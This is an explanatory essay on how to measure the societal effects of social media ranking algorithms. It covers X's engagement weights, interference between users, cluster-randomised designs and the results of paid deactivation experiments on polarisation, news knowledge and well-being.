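# Measuring the Effects of Social Media Recommender Systems on Society: Causal Evidence, Choice of Metrics and Authority to Decide

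## Recommender systems, societal outcomes and what a causal claim requires

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of a platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X run one. Some of them still offer the older alternative, a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Billions of people get part of their news and entertainment through ranked feeds, and critics blame those feeds for rising political polarisation, falling trust and poorer well-being.

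Timing alone cannot show whether the critics are right. Polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before social media, and several other developed countries have similar internet use without a similar rise (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, 2023). Twenty-two researchers wrote that survey of the field, some of them employees of Meta, Google and Spotify. To show that a feed causes harm, a researcher has to know how it changes what people see and how those people would have fared with a different feed.

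### How ranking works

Most large recommender systems follow the same few steps, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. Moderators and automatic filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining items, potentially billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and the highest-scoring items go into the feed. Many systems then make a last pass to keep one topic or source from filling the screen.

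X, formerly Twitter, has published its scoring in unusual detail. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) describes two pools of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from everywhere else that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A machine-learning model takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author, report it and so on. The score is a weighted sum:

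score = Σ (weight of the action × probability of the action)

In August 2026 X released the weights as well. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article in the Russian technology press, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for a report. The table applies four of these weights to two posts competing for the top place in one user's feed, a friend's holiday photograph and an insult aimed at a politician. The user follows both authors. The probabilities are hypothetical.

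| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| **Score** | | | **0.088** | | **0.144** |

The insult ranks first because of the weight on replies, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it as the photograph and four times as likely to dismiss it. If the reply weight were 1 instead of 5, the photograph would score 0.048 and the insult −0.016, so the photograph would rank first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 3.2.

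The weights multiply probabilities, not counts, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Some readers of the August code had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that it does. Antipov writes that X's developers added a correction the day after the release, explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like and would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. X also adjusts the sum afterwards. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75 and marks down an author's second and third posts.

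The model learns the probabilities from records of past behaviour. Those records cannot supply the weights, which express how much the company wants a reply compared with a like. Facebook set one such weight in 2017, when it began to count an emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, which drew on internal documents. When Facebook later turned to ranking by what it called meaningful social interactions, someone at the company asked in an internal note how rigorous research could settle the weight of a like against a comment in little over a month. Staff surveyed tens of thousands of users and examined the company's data, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that a significant amount of internal and external research informed the change.

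Companies also revise their weights often. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined Twitter's first release of its formula in 2023 and found that Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because they needed such frequent adjustment. The August 2026 figures are already out of date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a weaker source because it is one user's reading of X's code, reports that the "not interested" weight changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, and that a like now has a weight of 0.708.

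Engagement-based ranking orders items by the clicks, likes, comments, shares or viewing time they are likely to get. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour during ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can be poor. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

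That finding concerns what people see. Neither it nor published code shows how the posts affect them. Narayanan gives the example of paying subscribers, whose posts had their scores multiplied by two to four in the 2023 code. Only an experiment could show how much their reach grew as a result. It might have less than doubled or more than quadrupled, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to those responses.

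### Effects on a user, on users together and on a society

A recommender system's effect can be a change in one user, such as someone who comes to dislike the other party more as their feed fills with political insults. Effects on users as a group can differ from effects on each user. Suppose a thousand people each read three local news sites, with little overlap between one person's sites and another's, and a recommender system then moves everybody to the same six national sites. Each person now reads twice as many sites, but the number read across the group falls from nearly 3,000 to six. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, classified 144 articles partly by this distinction, because researchers measure "diversity" at both levels and the results can differ.

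A systemic effect is a change that a platform causes in a whole society, including people who don't use it. Stray and colleagues give COVID-19 as an example, though they note that nobody had studied the role of recommendations directly. There is evidence that misinformation, which was common on social media, lowered vaccination rates and so helped the virus spread. If recommendations spread some of that misinformation further, they may have affected the course of the disease. People without an account can still catch the virus, and they can live under a government that other people's feeds helped to elect. Adding up the effects on individual users will not necessarily give the systemic effect, because people influence one another and some changes outlast their causes.

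### Polarisation, trust and well-being

Researchers mostly measure these outcomes by asking people questions.

*Polarisation* can mean that people's positions on policy move apart (issue polarisation) or that they come to feel colder towards the other side than towards their own (affective polarisation). A standard measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate the Republican and Democratic parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who rates her own party 80 and the Republicans 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a count of at least twelve definitions of polarisation. Stray and colleagues distinguish polarisation from radicalisation, in which a small number of people break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence.

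A measure of *trust* has to specify who or what is trusted, such as other people, the news media, the courts or the government. The World Values Survey, which has run in dozens of countries since the 1980s, measures trust in other people by asking respondents whether, in general, most people can be trusted or you need to be very careful in dealing with them.

*Well-being* covers both people's circumstances, such as having a job or living in a safe place, and how they judge and feel about their own lives. Surveys of subjective well-being ask how much respondents agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", often on a scale from 1 to 7. Later sections discuss how well these questions measure what they are meant to measure.

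### A causal effect is a comparison

Suppose a user, Ana, spends two months with an engagement-based feed and then reports a thermometer gap of 55 degrees. The effect of the feed on Ana is 55 minus the gap she would have reported after the same two months with a chronological feed. If the second figure is 52, the feed added 3 degrees. But nobody can observe the second figure, because Ana did not use the chronological feed during those months. Statisticians write her outcome with the engagement-based feed as Y(1), her outcome with the chronological feed as Y(0), and the effect as Y(1) − Y(0). This effect cannot be measured directly for any individual, because only one of the two outcomes is ever observed.

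An obvious substitute is another person, such as Ben, who prefers the chronological feed and has a gap of 40. The 15-degree difference between them could come from the feeds, but it could equally come from whatever made Ana and Ben choose different feeds, or from their ages, towns or families. Ranked feeds make this problem worse, because a system that learns from Ana's behaviour will show her more angry posts if she was already replying to angry posts. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a short review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes this as a feedback loop that makes it hard to separate the role of algorithms from existing social forces. So the positive correlation between digital media use and polarisation, which Stray and colleagues report from a review of the literature, could arise because feeds polarise people or because polarised people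 use feeds more.

Randomisation gets round the missing figure by estimating the average effect across many users instead of the effect on Ana alone. Researchers recruit a few thousand users and toss a coin to assign each one to the engagement-based feed or the chronological feed. Because the toss doesn't depend on age, politics or temper, with enough people the two groups will be alike on average in all of these, including the traits that nobody thought to measure. The chronological group then shows roughly what would have happened to the engagement group under the chronological feed, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). An average effect of 3 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 3, or that some people moved by 20 and others moved the opposite way.

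The comparison must also match the claim. In an experiment on X published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed and the effect of switching it off for people who had used the algorithm. An experiment that pays people to leave a platform measures a different effect, because leaving removes friends' posts, adverts and scrolling time along with the ranking. Stray and colleagues observe that most research on social media and well-being was not designed to separate the ranking from everything else a platform does. The exact quantity a study is designed to estimate is its estimand, and two sound experiments with different estimands can give different answers and both be correct.

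Researchers can randomly assign thousands of users to two groups, but they cannot split a country this way, so random assignment directly supports claims about individuals rather than society. Even within an experiment, Pappalardo and colleagues note, the choices of people in the treated group always affect the control group.

### The size of an effect

Some scales run from 0 to 100 and others from 1 to 7, so researchers usually convert effects into standard deviations (SD) to compare them. The SD measures how much people differ from one another on a scale. When the answers form a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 30 degrees, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 3 degrees.

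An effect of this size is hard to notice in one person. Somebody in the middle of the population would move to about the 54th percentile. A random person from the group with the feed under test would have a larger gap than a random person from the other group about 53 times in 100, against 50 if the feed did nothing. The effect is also hard to detect in an experiment, which by the usual conventions needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of finding it. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Effects of this order are common in the field. Stray and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time, without random assignment, and linked social media use to a fall of 5 to 8 per cent of an SD in self-reported mental health.

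Whether 0.1 SD is small for a country is less clear. If a bell curve shifts up by 0.1 SD, the share of people more than two SD above the old average grows from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent. In a population of 100 million, that is roughly 600,000 more people with that level of hostility. This calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, which an average effect cannot establish.

### Three separate questions

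Arguments about feeds tend to conflate three questions, though answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether anyone can measure the effect of a recommender system on a society. The second is which measure, if any, a platform could take as a target. The third is who should have the authority to choose that measure and to judge whether the platform has met the target.

*X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the experiment on X, reports that switching the algorithm on shifted users' political opinions in a more conservative direction, and that the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The study involved nearly 5,000 users. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it does not follow that a regulator, or X, should push those opinions back, because an effect can be real and well measured without anyone having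 the right to correct it. Many people who dislike the finding would dislike a government target for the nation's political opinions even more.

A platform could also sincerely adopt a goal that hardly anyone disputes and have no metric to guide its decisions. Users' long-term well-being is one such goal. Stray and colleagues count it among the major open problems of the field. Researchers have not agreed how to define it in each context, how to measure it in a working product, or how to optimise for something that takes months or years to show.

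The list of values in Stray and colleagues' survey shows how much the choice of values depends on who takes part. They built it partly from a workshop of about 40 people, almost all based in the United States. Of the 29 who stated their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. The researchers expected this bias and brought in other traditions to offset it, including African philosophies that stress the bonds between people. Platforms still set their own weights, although in the European Union the Digital Services Act now requires the largest of them to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services.

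## Why effects on individuals do not add up to an effect on society

Most experiments on feeds change the ranking for a few thousand users and leave everyone else's unchanged. Changing everyone's feed would probably affect each person differently from changing that person's feed alone, because other people write, share and react to most of what a user sees on a social network. A small effect in these experiments therefore does not establish that the feed has little effect on the country, though readers often draw that conclusion.

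### The society-level estimand

Suppose the question is whether a country would be less polarised with a chronological feed than with engagement-based ranking. The society-level estimand is the average polarisation if everyone used the chronological feed, minus the average if everyone used engagement-based ranking over the same months. A small trial instead estimates how much polarisation changes among a few people who switch to the chronological feed while the rest of the country stays on engagement-based ranking.

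Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, writes the two quantities out for teenagers who quit social media. Each person's outcome depends on her own treatment and on a list of everybody else's:

local effect = Y(she quits, nobody else does) − Y(nobody quits)

global effect = Y(everybody quits) − Y(nobody quits)

Averaging each over the population gives the two estimands. Felton illustrates the difference with quitting smoking in a badly ventilated block of flats full of heavy smokers. A person who quits alone still breathes her neighbours' smoke, so she benefits much less than if everyone in the block quit.

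Effects on individuals add up to the effect on society if nobody's outcome depends on anybody else's treatment. Statisticians call a violation of this condition "interference". Researchers rely on the condition in the standard analysis of an experiment, usually without mentioning it, as part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA).

### A model with two effects

A simple equation shows what a trial can miss:

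Y = a + bT + cS

Y is a person's affective polarisation in standard deviations. T is 1 if that person has feed B and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of all users who have feed B. The number b is the effect of a person's own feed, and c is the effect of everyone else's.

Suppose the average outcome is a + bT + cS, where T is 1 for users on feed B and 0 for users on feed A, and S is the share of all users on feed B. If a trial gives feed B to 1 per cent of users, the average is a + b + 0.01c among them and a + 0.01c among the controls, so the difference is b. A bigger trial still measures only b. With half of all users on feed B, S is 0.5 for both groups, so the c term still cancels. Moving everybody from A to B changes both T and S from 0 to 1, so the average changes by b + c.

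The following numbers are invented.

| | b | c | The trial finds | A full switch gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's feeds add to the effect | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Other people's feeds work against it | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

In the first row, people with calmer feeds might pass on fewer insults, so their friends calm down too, and the full effect is more than four times what the trial found. In the second row, a chronological feed might show more posts from whoever posts most often. If the most partisan accounts respond by posting all day, polarisation rises overall, even though each user's own switch lowers it. The two trials would produce the same result. People without an account always have T = 0, so any effect on them comes through c.

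The equation is too simple in at least one respect, because the two effects can depend on each other. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system for such experiments and mentions features that two people can use only if both have them. For a feature like that, b and c are both close to zero and the benefit comes from an additional term, dTS. A trial on 1 per cent of users would find a hundredth of that benefit.

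To separate b from c, researchers need groups in which S differs. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) reports an offline trial that varied the share of households in each village that received lessons on maternal and child health. In some villages no households received them, in some all did, and in others between 5 and 75 per cent did. Knowledge about taking folic acid before pregnancy improved by about 6 per cent among people with two friends or fewer and by about 11 per cent among those with three or more. The trial did not randomise friendships, so sociable people may simply learn faster, but the difference is what one would expect if neighbours passed the lessons on.

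### Outcomes with thresholds

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that feeds, users and institutions form a complex system, in which interactions produce results that nobody could predict from the parts alone. They describe four obstacles to inferring effects on society from effects on individuals: outcomes that are not sums of their parts, dependence on history, feedback over time and interference. These overlap a good deal, since most of them come from people reacting to one another.

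A power grid shows how a whole can behave differently from its parts. Suppose ten lines share a load of 800 megawatts, and each shuts down above 85. Each carries 80, so an engineer who tests them one at a time will find nothing wrong. But if one fails, the other nine must carry almost 89 each, so they shut down too and there is a blackout. If the load were 5 per cent lower, at 760 megawatts, the nine would carry 84.4 each after the same failure and keep working.

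Elections have thresholds of this kind. A feed that moves half a per cent of voters changes the result only in close districts, but that can be enough to change the government. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also put affective polarisation in this class, because it concerns relations between groups. That seems less clear-cut to me, because a country's average thermometer gap is an ordinary average of individual answers. It is hard to predict from a small trial because the answers influence one another.

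For example, in a nationwide US experiment, Facebook showed some users a message that let them announce that they had voted and see how many others had. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount, the message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and about 280,000 more through their friends, so the total effect was between five and six times the direct effect.

### Hysteresis

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history, so removing a cause does not undo its effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate this with Duolingo, a language-learning app. If researchers asked long-standing users to stop for a week, the users would keep nearly all their fluency, but that would not show that they had learned nothing from years of lessons.

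Experiments that take a platform or a feature away face the same difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that several years of use raised a person's hostility by 0.20 SD, and that this increase fades by 5 per cent a month after the person stops. A perfect six-week trial would find an effect of about 0.015 SD, which is correct for six weeks of abstention but about one-thirteenth of the effect of the years of use.

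Felton points out that to learn what social media does to teenagers, one would compare a sixteen-year-old who has used it for two years with one who never has. The usual trial compares one who has used it for two years and three weeks with one who used it for two years and then stopped for three weeks. A habit of comparing oneself with influencers may survive the three-week break, so the trial could miss this effect.

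Past recommendations may also have shaped which accounts a user follows, and that influence remains when researchers change the ranking because the user still follows the same accounts. This is consistent with the experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, in which switching the algorithm on shifted opinions but switching it off did not shift them back.

Hysteresis also means that moving everyone from feed A to feed B now could have a different effect from never having had feed A. A regulator deciding what to do next wants to know the effect of moving everyone now. Someone who blames feeds for a decade of rising polarisation is claiming that the country would be different if it had never had feed A. If the effects are hard to reverse, feed A could have changed the country a great deal even though moving everyone to feed B now would change almost nothing. Even a trial on an entire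 country would measure only the effect of moving now.

### Feedback, and people who post for an audience

Some effects grow, shrink or reverse over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a two-week trial of giving up smoking would show irritability and weight gain but miss the health benefits. On a platform, users' behaviour shapes the ranking, which in turn shapes their behaviour, so a measurement at one moment cannot show whether a viewer's tastes or YouTube's recommendations came first.

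Another feedback loop involves the people who write the posts. Creators earn money from attention, and politicians and journalists depend on it too, so they have reason to produce more of whatever a feed rewards. Suppose a senator's insults bring many replies, and a new feed would halve the replies from people who use it. If 1 per cent of her audience gets the new feed, she loses half a per cent of her replies and will not notice, but if everyone gets it, she loses half and may change how she writes. Her new posts would then reach her whole audience, as well as people without accounts who read about them in newspapers. A small trial cannot detect this effect, because it leaves her incentives almost unchanged.

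There is some evidence that politicians learn from the response to their posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite work by Frimer and colleagues, who measured a 23 per cent increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed part of it to the positive response that uncivil tweets received. Felton suggests that news outlets may likewise publish more negative stories if users share them more often. Somebody who quits social media but reads the news will then still see those stories.

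Adaptation can also work the other way. Felton notes that widespread use may push companies to remove harmful content or create a market for apps that limit screen time. Creators may exploit a new feed in ways its designers did not foresee. This part of c is probably the hardest to measure, since it takes months to develop and occurs only if the change is large enough for professionals to care about.

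### Interference between users

Interference also occurs directly between friends. A user in a trial who gets a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through engagement-based ranking and shared. The algorithm that the trial was supposed to remove therefore still partly shapes her feed, which reduces the difference between her and the controls.

Felton describes several such routes for a teenager, Alice, who quits social media while her friends keep using it. Her friends show posts to her on their phones. If heavy use has made them anxious, their anxiety may spread to her. If they arrange their social lives online, she misses out, so quitting alone may make her lonelier even if she would be happier in a school where nobody used social media. In that last case, b and c have opposite signs in the model, as in the table's second row.

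A small trial can still give a valid estimate of what happens when one person quits and others don't. Felton distinguishes interference among participants from interference between participants and everyone else. One trial recruited 80 Italian-speaking Instagram users through advertisements. Few of them are likely to have known one another, so the first kind of interference was probably slight. It is more of a problem in a trial among students at one university, because participants in the two groups may be friends.

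### Randomising clusters, regions and weeks

The obvious remedy is to change the feeds of whole groups. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, proposed dividing a social network into clusters of closely connected people and randomly assigning a feed to each cluster. Most of a user's contacts then have the same feed as the user. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, proved that this reduces bias under certain conditions, even when interference could extend across the whole network.

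Platforms have used the method for years. LinkedIn has its own version, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). At Facebook, Karrer and colleagues tested their clustering on a graph of about 2 billion points and 90 billion links. Their system randomises some users individually and others by cluster within one experiment, and there is interference if the estimated effects differ between the two groups.

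Two cases come from Facebook. In the first, which lasted two weeks, Facebook changed how people reply to Stories, its short-lived photo and video posts, by hiding a row of emojis behind a single button. In the second, it moved job advertisements with few applicants up its listings and randomised this change by commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work.

| Outcome | Randomising users | Randomising clusters |
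|---|---|---|
| Emoji replies that viewers sent | −23.6% | −23.8% |
| Emoji replies that creators received | +0.7% (indistinguishable from zero) | −6.4% |
| Creators who received any feedback | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Applications to jobs with no earlier applicants | +71.8% | +49.7% |

The ordinary test and the cluster trial agree on the effect on people sending replies. Every reply sent is also a reply received, so a full launch would have cut both by roughly 24 per cent. The ordinary test missed nearly all of the drop in replies received, because creators in both groups heard from viewers in both groups. The cluster trial did better but found only about a quarter of the drop, because only around 40 per cent of interactions stayed inside a cluster.

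The same leak would affect a trial on polarisation. If 40 per cent of a user's relevant contacts share her cluster, the trial estimates b + 0.4c. With the first set of invented numbers, that is −0.07, which is closer to the full effect of −0.13 than the −0.03 from individual randomisation, but still well short of it.

In the jobs experiment, the ordinary test erred in the opposite direction. Once users with the new listing had applied for a neglected job, it no longer counted as neglected when a control user applied for it. This lowered the control group's score and made the new listing look more effective than it was. Randomising by region also let the team see employers' reactions for the first time. The probability that an employer posted another job rose by 17 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

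Experiments that compare regions suit job markets because few people commute between regions. They suit social media less well because political posts cross regional borders easily, and a national newspaper or a senator with followers across the country will not adapt to a feed that exists in only half of it. Comparing whole countries would capture more of the effect, but there are few countries and they differ greatly.

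Researchers can also randomise by time period, giving everyone in a region feed A in some weeks and feed B in others, in random order. Because all users in the region have the same feed in any given week, this removes interference between groups of users. The method works for outcomes that respond and reset quickly, such as which posts people see. Hysteresis is a problem when measuring trust or hostility, because what people read in week one still affects their survey answers in week two.

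Researchers outside the companies have begun with smaller groups, such as households. Princeton University and the Indonesian polling firm Saiful Mujani Research and Consulting (SMRC) recruited 1,502 social media users in 30 provincial capitals. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports that they asked 399 people to quit five platforms for a month, asked 701 to quit together with the willing adults in their household, and kept 402 as controls. On a 100-point index of well-being, the people asked to quit individually gained 0.8 points relative to the controls, and the household group gained 1.6. Only the household group's gain was statistically significant.

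That result fits the idea that quitting together has a larger effect than quitting alone. Felton calls the trial suggestive, and the evidence is no stronger than that. The household group was larger, which made an effect of a given size easier to detect, and finding a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the effects differ. A household is also a small part of anyone's social world, and Felton notes that only about a third of the other household members complied.

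A trial in Bradford, in the north of England, randomises whole school year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15. NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* describes an app that limits the pupils' daily social media use and blocks access at night for six weeks. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, lists anxiety as the main outcome. Friends in the same year will have the same restrictions, though friends in other years may not.

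### What precision costs

To compare two means at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations, each arm of the trial needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For d = 0.03 that is about 17,400 per arm. An effect of 0.060 SD, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, found for leaving Facebook, needs about 4,400.

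Clusters raise the price because people in the same cluster resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. With m people in each cluster, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 10.99, so the trial now needs about 192,000 people per arm, in 192 clusters.

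The feed has to change for everyone in a cluster, but researchers need to interview only some of them. With 100 interviews per cluster, clustering about doubles the required sample, to 34,700 interviews per arm, but the number of clusters needed rises to 347 per arm. At this correlation, a cluster never provides more information than 100 independent people would, however large its population. A trial that assigned 25 large regions to each arm could therefore detect effects no smaller than about 0.08 SD.

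Researchers can make cluster experiments more precise by adjusting for what they already know about each cluster. Karrer and colleagues cut the standard errors of commuting-zone experiments by over 30 per cent in this way, about as much as doubling the sample would. Even so, the margin of error in the jobs experiment was three and a half times as wide with regions as with individual users.

These calculations assume that the effect stays at 0.03. If a full switch gives −0.13, a cluster trial without leaks needs only about ten clusters of 1,000 per arm, and one that finds −0.07 because of leaks needs about 35, though the formula is somewhat optimistic with so few clusters. A cluster trial therefore needs the fewest clusters when other people's feeds have a large effect, which is also when clustering matters most. If c is small, researchers need many more clusters to remove a very small bias.

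### Whether the direction of the bias can be known

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect individual trials to usually understate effects on society. People in the treatment and control groups share content with each other, the effects of years of past use persist through a short withdrawal, and slow feedback has no time to develop. They accept that trials can also overstate effects. For example, a fact-checking label may work well on people who see it but do little across a whole platform, because many users see the post before the label appears.

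In the model, the direction of a trial's bias depends on how people affect one another. A trial understates the full effect when b and c have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, the trial overstates the effect if c is smaller in magnitude than b, and gets the direction wrong if c is larger.

The direction of the error can sometimes be known in advance. If people copy or pass on what they see, treated users make the controls more like themselves, and the trial will usually underestimate the effect on society. It will overestimate the effect if users are competing for something scarce. Twitter's multiplier for paying subscribers is an extreme example of such competition. It could greatly raise one account's reach, but if every account had it, the ranking would be the same as before and nobody would gain.

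Trials on individuals may underestimate social media's effect on polarisation across society because friends pass on anger. They may also overestimate the benefit of a new feed, because creators compete for attention and may adapt in ways that cancel it. For short withdrawal trials, an underestimate seems the better guess, partly because the effects of past use may persist after people stop (hysteresis). The size of this possible bias is unknown, so a null result is compatible with either a large effect on society or none.

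### What individual trials can still settle

Defenders of individual trials can grant most of this and still reply that such trials identify mechanisms, test changes that a platform could make, and rule out large direct effects.

The reply is strongest when the decision is individual. Someone who takes a month off Instagram will do so while others stay on it, which is the situation the trial measured. Bak-Coleman and colleagues agree, and they also accept some inferences to a whole platform. If a change to the ranking reduces the violent content in one user's feed, it is reasonable to expect that applying it to everyone would reduce the reach of violent content, because the ranking affects that outcome fairly directly. Karrer and colleagues, who built a system for detecting interference, expect that many product changes don't need it.

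The reply is weaker when the claim concerns attitudes across a country. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, researchers who ran the 2020 election experiments jointly with Meta argued that their results rule out moderate or larger effects on polarisation. Those experiments randomised individuals, so they could rule out only a large b over a few months. Extending that conclusion to society requires an argument that c is small, which a more precise estimate of b cannot provide.

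A precise estimate of b still shows how much of a claimed effect on society would have to arise in some other way. Suppose a trial shows with 95 per cent confidence that b lies between −0.03 and +0.01, and a critic maintains that switching everyone to feed B would lower polarisation by 0.30 SD. At least 0.27 SD of that reduction must then come through other people, or through changes too slow for the trial to detect. The critic has to identify those people or changes and look for evidence of them. Karrer and colleagues met a similar argument inside Facebook, where engineers with disappointing test results sometimes claimed that interference had hidden the benefits. The company was able to check such claims by running the two kinds of randomisation side by side.

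## Experiments that pay people to leave a platform

Researchers outside Facebook cannot change its ranking, but they can pay people to stop using it. They recruit users, offer a random group money to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks, check that the accounts stay deactivated, and then survey both groups. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of leaving on a person when almost everyone else stays.

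### How the design works

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial of this kind, which ran before the US presidential election of November 2020. Meta, which owns both platforms, put invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users. Of these, 673,388 clicked, 52,821 agreed to take part and to leave Facebook for the payment offered, and 19,857 completed the first survey and met the other conditions, such as using Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. A parallel trial on Instagram had 15,585 participants.

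The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks. They offered the others, the control group, $25 to stay away for the first week only. Paying both groups puts everyone through the same procedure, so the two groups have similar reasons to drop out or to guess which answers the researchers want. Because both groups were paid to stay away for the first week, the results show the effect of five extra weeks away.

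Some people took the offer and then logged back in. According to Meta's records, 15 to 20 per cent of the group paid to leave used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90 per cent of the controls. The difference between the groups therefore understates the effect of staying away completely, so the researchers scaled that difference up. If the groups differ by 0.050 SD and the payment cut the number of days people used Facebook by 87 per cent, the estimated effect of staying away completely is 0.050 / 0.87, or about 0.057 SD.

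Meta funded the work and employed several of the authors. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

### Polarisation and knowledge

Two smaller trials came first. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to leave for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, ran a one-week trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2019. The table gives the effects of leaving, measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant. For the trials run in 2020, this means not significant after correction for multiple tests.

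| Trial | Time away | People | Polarisation or hostility | Knowledge | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US, 2018 | 4 weeks | 2,897 randomised | Issue −0.10; affective −0.06* | News −0.19 | Anxiety −0.10 |
| Facebook, Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 1 week | 353 completed | Regard for other ethnic groups −0.24 | News −0.27 | Anxiety −0.37 |
| Facebook, US, 2020 | 5 extra weeks | 19,857 | Affective −0.031* | News −0.098 | Emotional state +0.060 |
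| Instagram, US, 2020 | 5 extra weeks | 15,585 | Affective −0.030* | Overall index near zero* | Emotional state +0.041* |

The 2018 trial is the best experimental evidence that leaving Facebook makes people less polarised, but its clearest result, a fall in issue polarisation, did not recur in 2020. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in 2020 ruled out effects on issue polarisation larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, on both platforms. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people hear so much about politics during a presidential campaign, whether or not they use Facebook, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

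They call the effect on affective polarisation small relative to its long-term growth in the United States, which has averaged 0.021 SD a year since 1978. But a fall of 0.031 SD in five weeks would undo about a year and a half of that growth. The stronger reason for caution is that the interval for Facebook runs from almost exactly zero to a fall of 0.062 SD.

Leaving Facebook consistently made people less informed about the news. In 2020, for example, leavers were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They may also have become slightly better at telling true stories from misinformation (by 0.042 SD, not significant after correction), and fewer of them believed that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. These results make sense if Facebook spreads both news and falsehoods. Leavers also participated less in politics (by 0.167 SD), mostly because they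 posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. Any effect on turnout was smaller than about 1.6 percentage points.

### A shift in votes that failed the test

The 2020 researchers scored a reported vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, so Trump's margin over Biden among all participants, including non-voters, fell by 2.6 points. This is equivalent to 1.3 per cent of participants switching from Trump to Biden. Trump's share of the two-party vote fell by 1.16 points. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so a shift of this size across the electorate could change who becomes president.

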